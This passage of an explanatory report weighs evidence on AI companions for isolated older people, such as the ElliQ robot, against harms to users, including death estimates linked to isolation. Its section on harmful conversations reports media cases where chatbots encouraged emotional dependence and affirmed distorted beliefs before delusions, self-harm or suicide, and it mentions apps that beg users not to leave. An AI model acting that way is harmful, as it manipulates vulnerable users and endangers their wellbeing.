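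Researchers don't know how many chatbot users become less lonely but more isolated. In the French trial by Fréget and colleagues, daily personal conversations with AI left people both lonelier and more isolated on average. Becoming less lonely but more isolated seems more likely among people who choose a companion and find it satisfying, and the trials have hardly studied them.

### People with little company to lose

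For a housebound widow who speaks to a carer twice a week, a chatbot may be an improvement even if it is a poor substitute for company. If it can call for help, it could also do some of what a neighbour does.

The best-known attempt to help such people is ElliQ, a tabletop robot made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics. It starts conversations by itself, gives health reminders and makes video calls. New York's Office for the Aging had given it to more than 300 older adults by September 2023 and planned to distribute 834, according to Fortune (2023). One recipient, a widow named Elicati, was shaken but unhurt after a fall at home. ElliQ heard her and rang her neighbour, then her daughter in another state.

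This is the protection that isolated people lack, and it does not depend on whether ElliQ makes them feel less lonely. A fall alarm could do the same, but only if its owner is wearing it or can reach it. One fall without injury cannot show that the device saves lives.

The Office for the Aging reported a 95% reduction in loneliness among 107 people who had used ElliQ for at least 30 days. The figure comes from *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024), an article written partly by employees of ElliQ's maker. The 95% probably refers to the share of users who reported feeling less lonely, because a 95% fall in average loneliness would be extraordinary.

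The programme had no control group. Elicati had lost her husband of 65 years less than a year before Fortune interviewed her, and grief often eases with time. People who disliked ElliQ may also have stopped using it before the 30 days were up.

In a wider survey of ElliQ users, 80% agreed that they felt less lonely when the robot was with them, and 56% agreed that it helped them connect with other people. But 38% of those approached did not answer, and those who did had used ElliQ on more days. The company also had the robot ask the questions, and some users may have been reluctant to tell it that it didn't help. Broadbent and colleagues acknowledge that randomised trials are needed.

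The 56% matters most for isolation. ElliQ could add to people's human contact, whereas an app that begs them not to leave is more likely to reduce it. ElliQ's co-founder, Dor Skuler, told WAMC (2023) that he designed it to be clearly a robot, "not your friend". Even so, Broadbent and colleagues report that many people who tested it for six months or more came to consider it a friend. Skuler also said that it could have unhealthy consequences for the wrong users.

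Bennett describes a similar benefit from an ordinary voice assistant. Valerie Jones of the University of Nebraska–Lincoln and her colleagues gave Amazon Echo devices to 34 people over 50 who lived alone. One participant used his to video-call a niece he had not seen for a long time. Loneliness fell slightly over three months, and more so among people whose device had a screen. The video calls may have helped them more than talking to Alexa did.

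Studies with a comparison group are rarer. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes one in which 30 older adults living alone had an AI care robot for two months and 30 others did not. Isolation, loneliness and depression all improved more in the robot group. Data from another robot, Hyodol, showed no statistically significant reduction in loneliness or depression. The positive study was small and needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

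Because older people are much more likely to die, even a small benefit to them could outweigh the harm to many younger users. In Lyu and colleagues' study, isolated people whose level of isolation did not change died at a rate of 4.4% a year, or 440 deaths among 10,000 people. If isolation itself raises the risk of death by 32%, it accounts for about 107 of those deaths. A companion device that removed a tenth of this added risk would prevent about 11 deaths a year, more than the 6.4 extra deaths among a million younger users. No study has shown that a companion device removes any of it, so this calculation is only a reason to test such devices properly.

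Families or care services may also treat the device as a reason to visit less. A daughter who used to phone every morning may stop once she knows that ElliQ will ring her in an emergency. Her mother would then lose that company, however little it was. In another study in the scoping review, some participants in London and Osaka worried that a companion robot might replace human contact in this way.

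### Deaths linked to harmful conversations

News reports have linked chatbots to deaths much more directly than through isolation. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarises a 2026 review by Chung and colleagues of 36 media-reported cases, which included delusions, self-harm and suicide. In these accounts, the chatbots encouraged people to rely on them emotionally and confirmed distorted beliefs. Some people came to harm within 48 hours of starting to use a chatbot, and others after weeks or months.

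Isolation, by contrast, would mostly act over years, through untreated illness, unhealthy habits or the absence of help, and no single conversation would be to blame. The remedies also differ. A chatbot that recognises a suicidal user and directs her to a crisis line could save her life, but this would not help a man who has stopped seeing his friends. Limiting how long people chat might help him, but it might not protect her, because even a short conversation can be dangerous.

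Media reports can show that serious harm occurs after chatbot use, but not how often, because journalists seek out the worst cases. The reports also cannot easily show whether the harm would have happened without the chatbot, since people in distress may turn to one because they are already in danger.

Reports of averted suicide have similar limits. If Replika did stop 30 students in Maples and colleagues' 2024 survey from thinking about suicide, that is a great benefit, but it doesn't mean 30 lives were saved, because most people who think about suicide do not die by it. It would also be a mistake to subtract such cases from the estimates for isolation, because a companion could help someone through a crisis and still leave them with fewer friends ten years later.

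The two kinds of harm can overlap. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from people among the less obvious harms of chatbots, and notes that they may come before a crisis. Someone who has withdrawn from his friends has fewer people who might notice if he becomes suicidal.

This overlap makes it harder to apply the mortality ratios to young users. Most people who died in the cohort studies were older and had conditions such as heart disease and cancer. Suicide accounts for a much larger share of deaths among young adults. If isolation affects suicide more strongly than it affects heart disease, a ratio of 1.32 could be too low for a 20-year-old, even though her chance of dying in a given year is very small.
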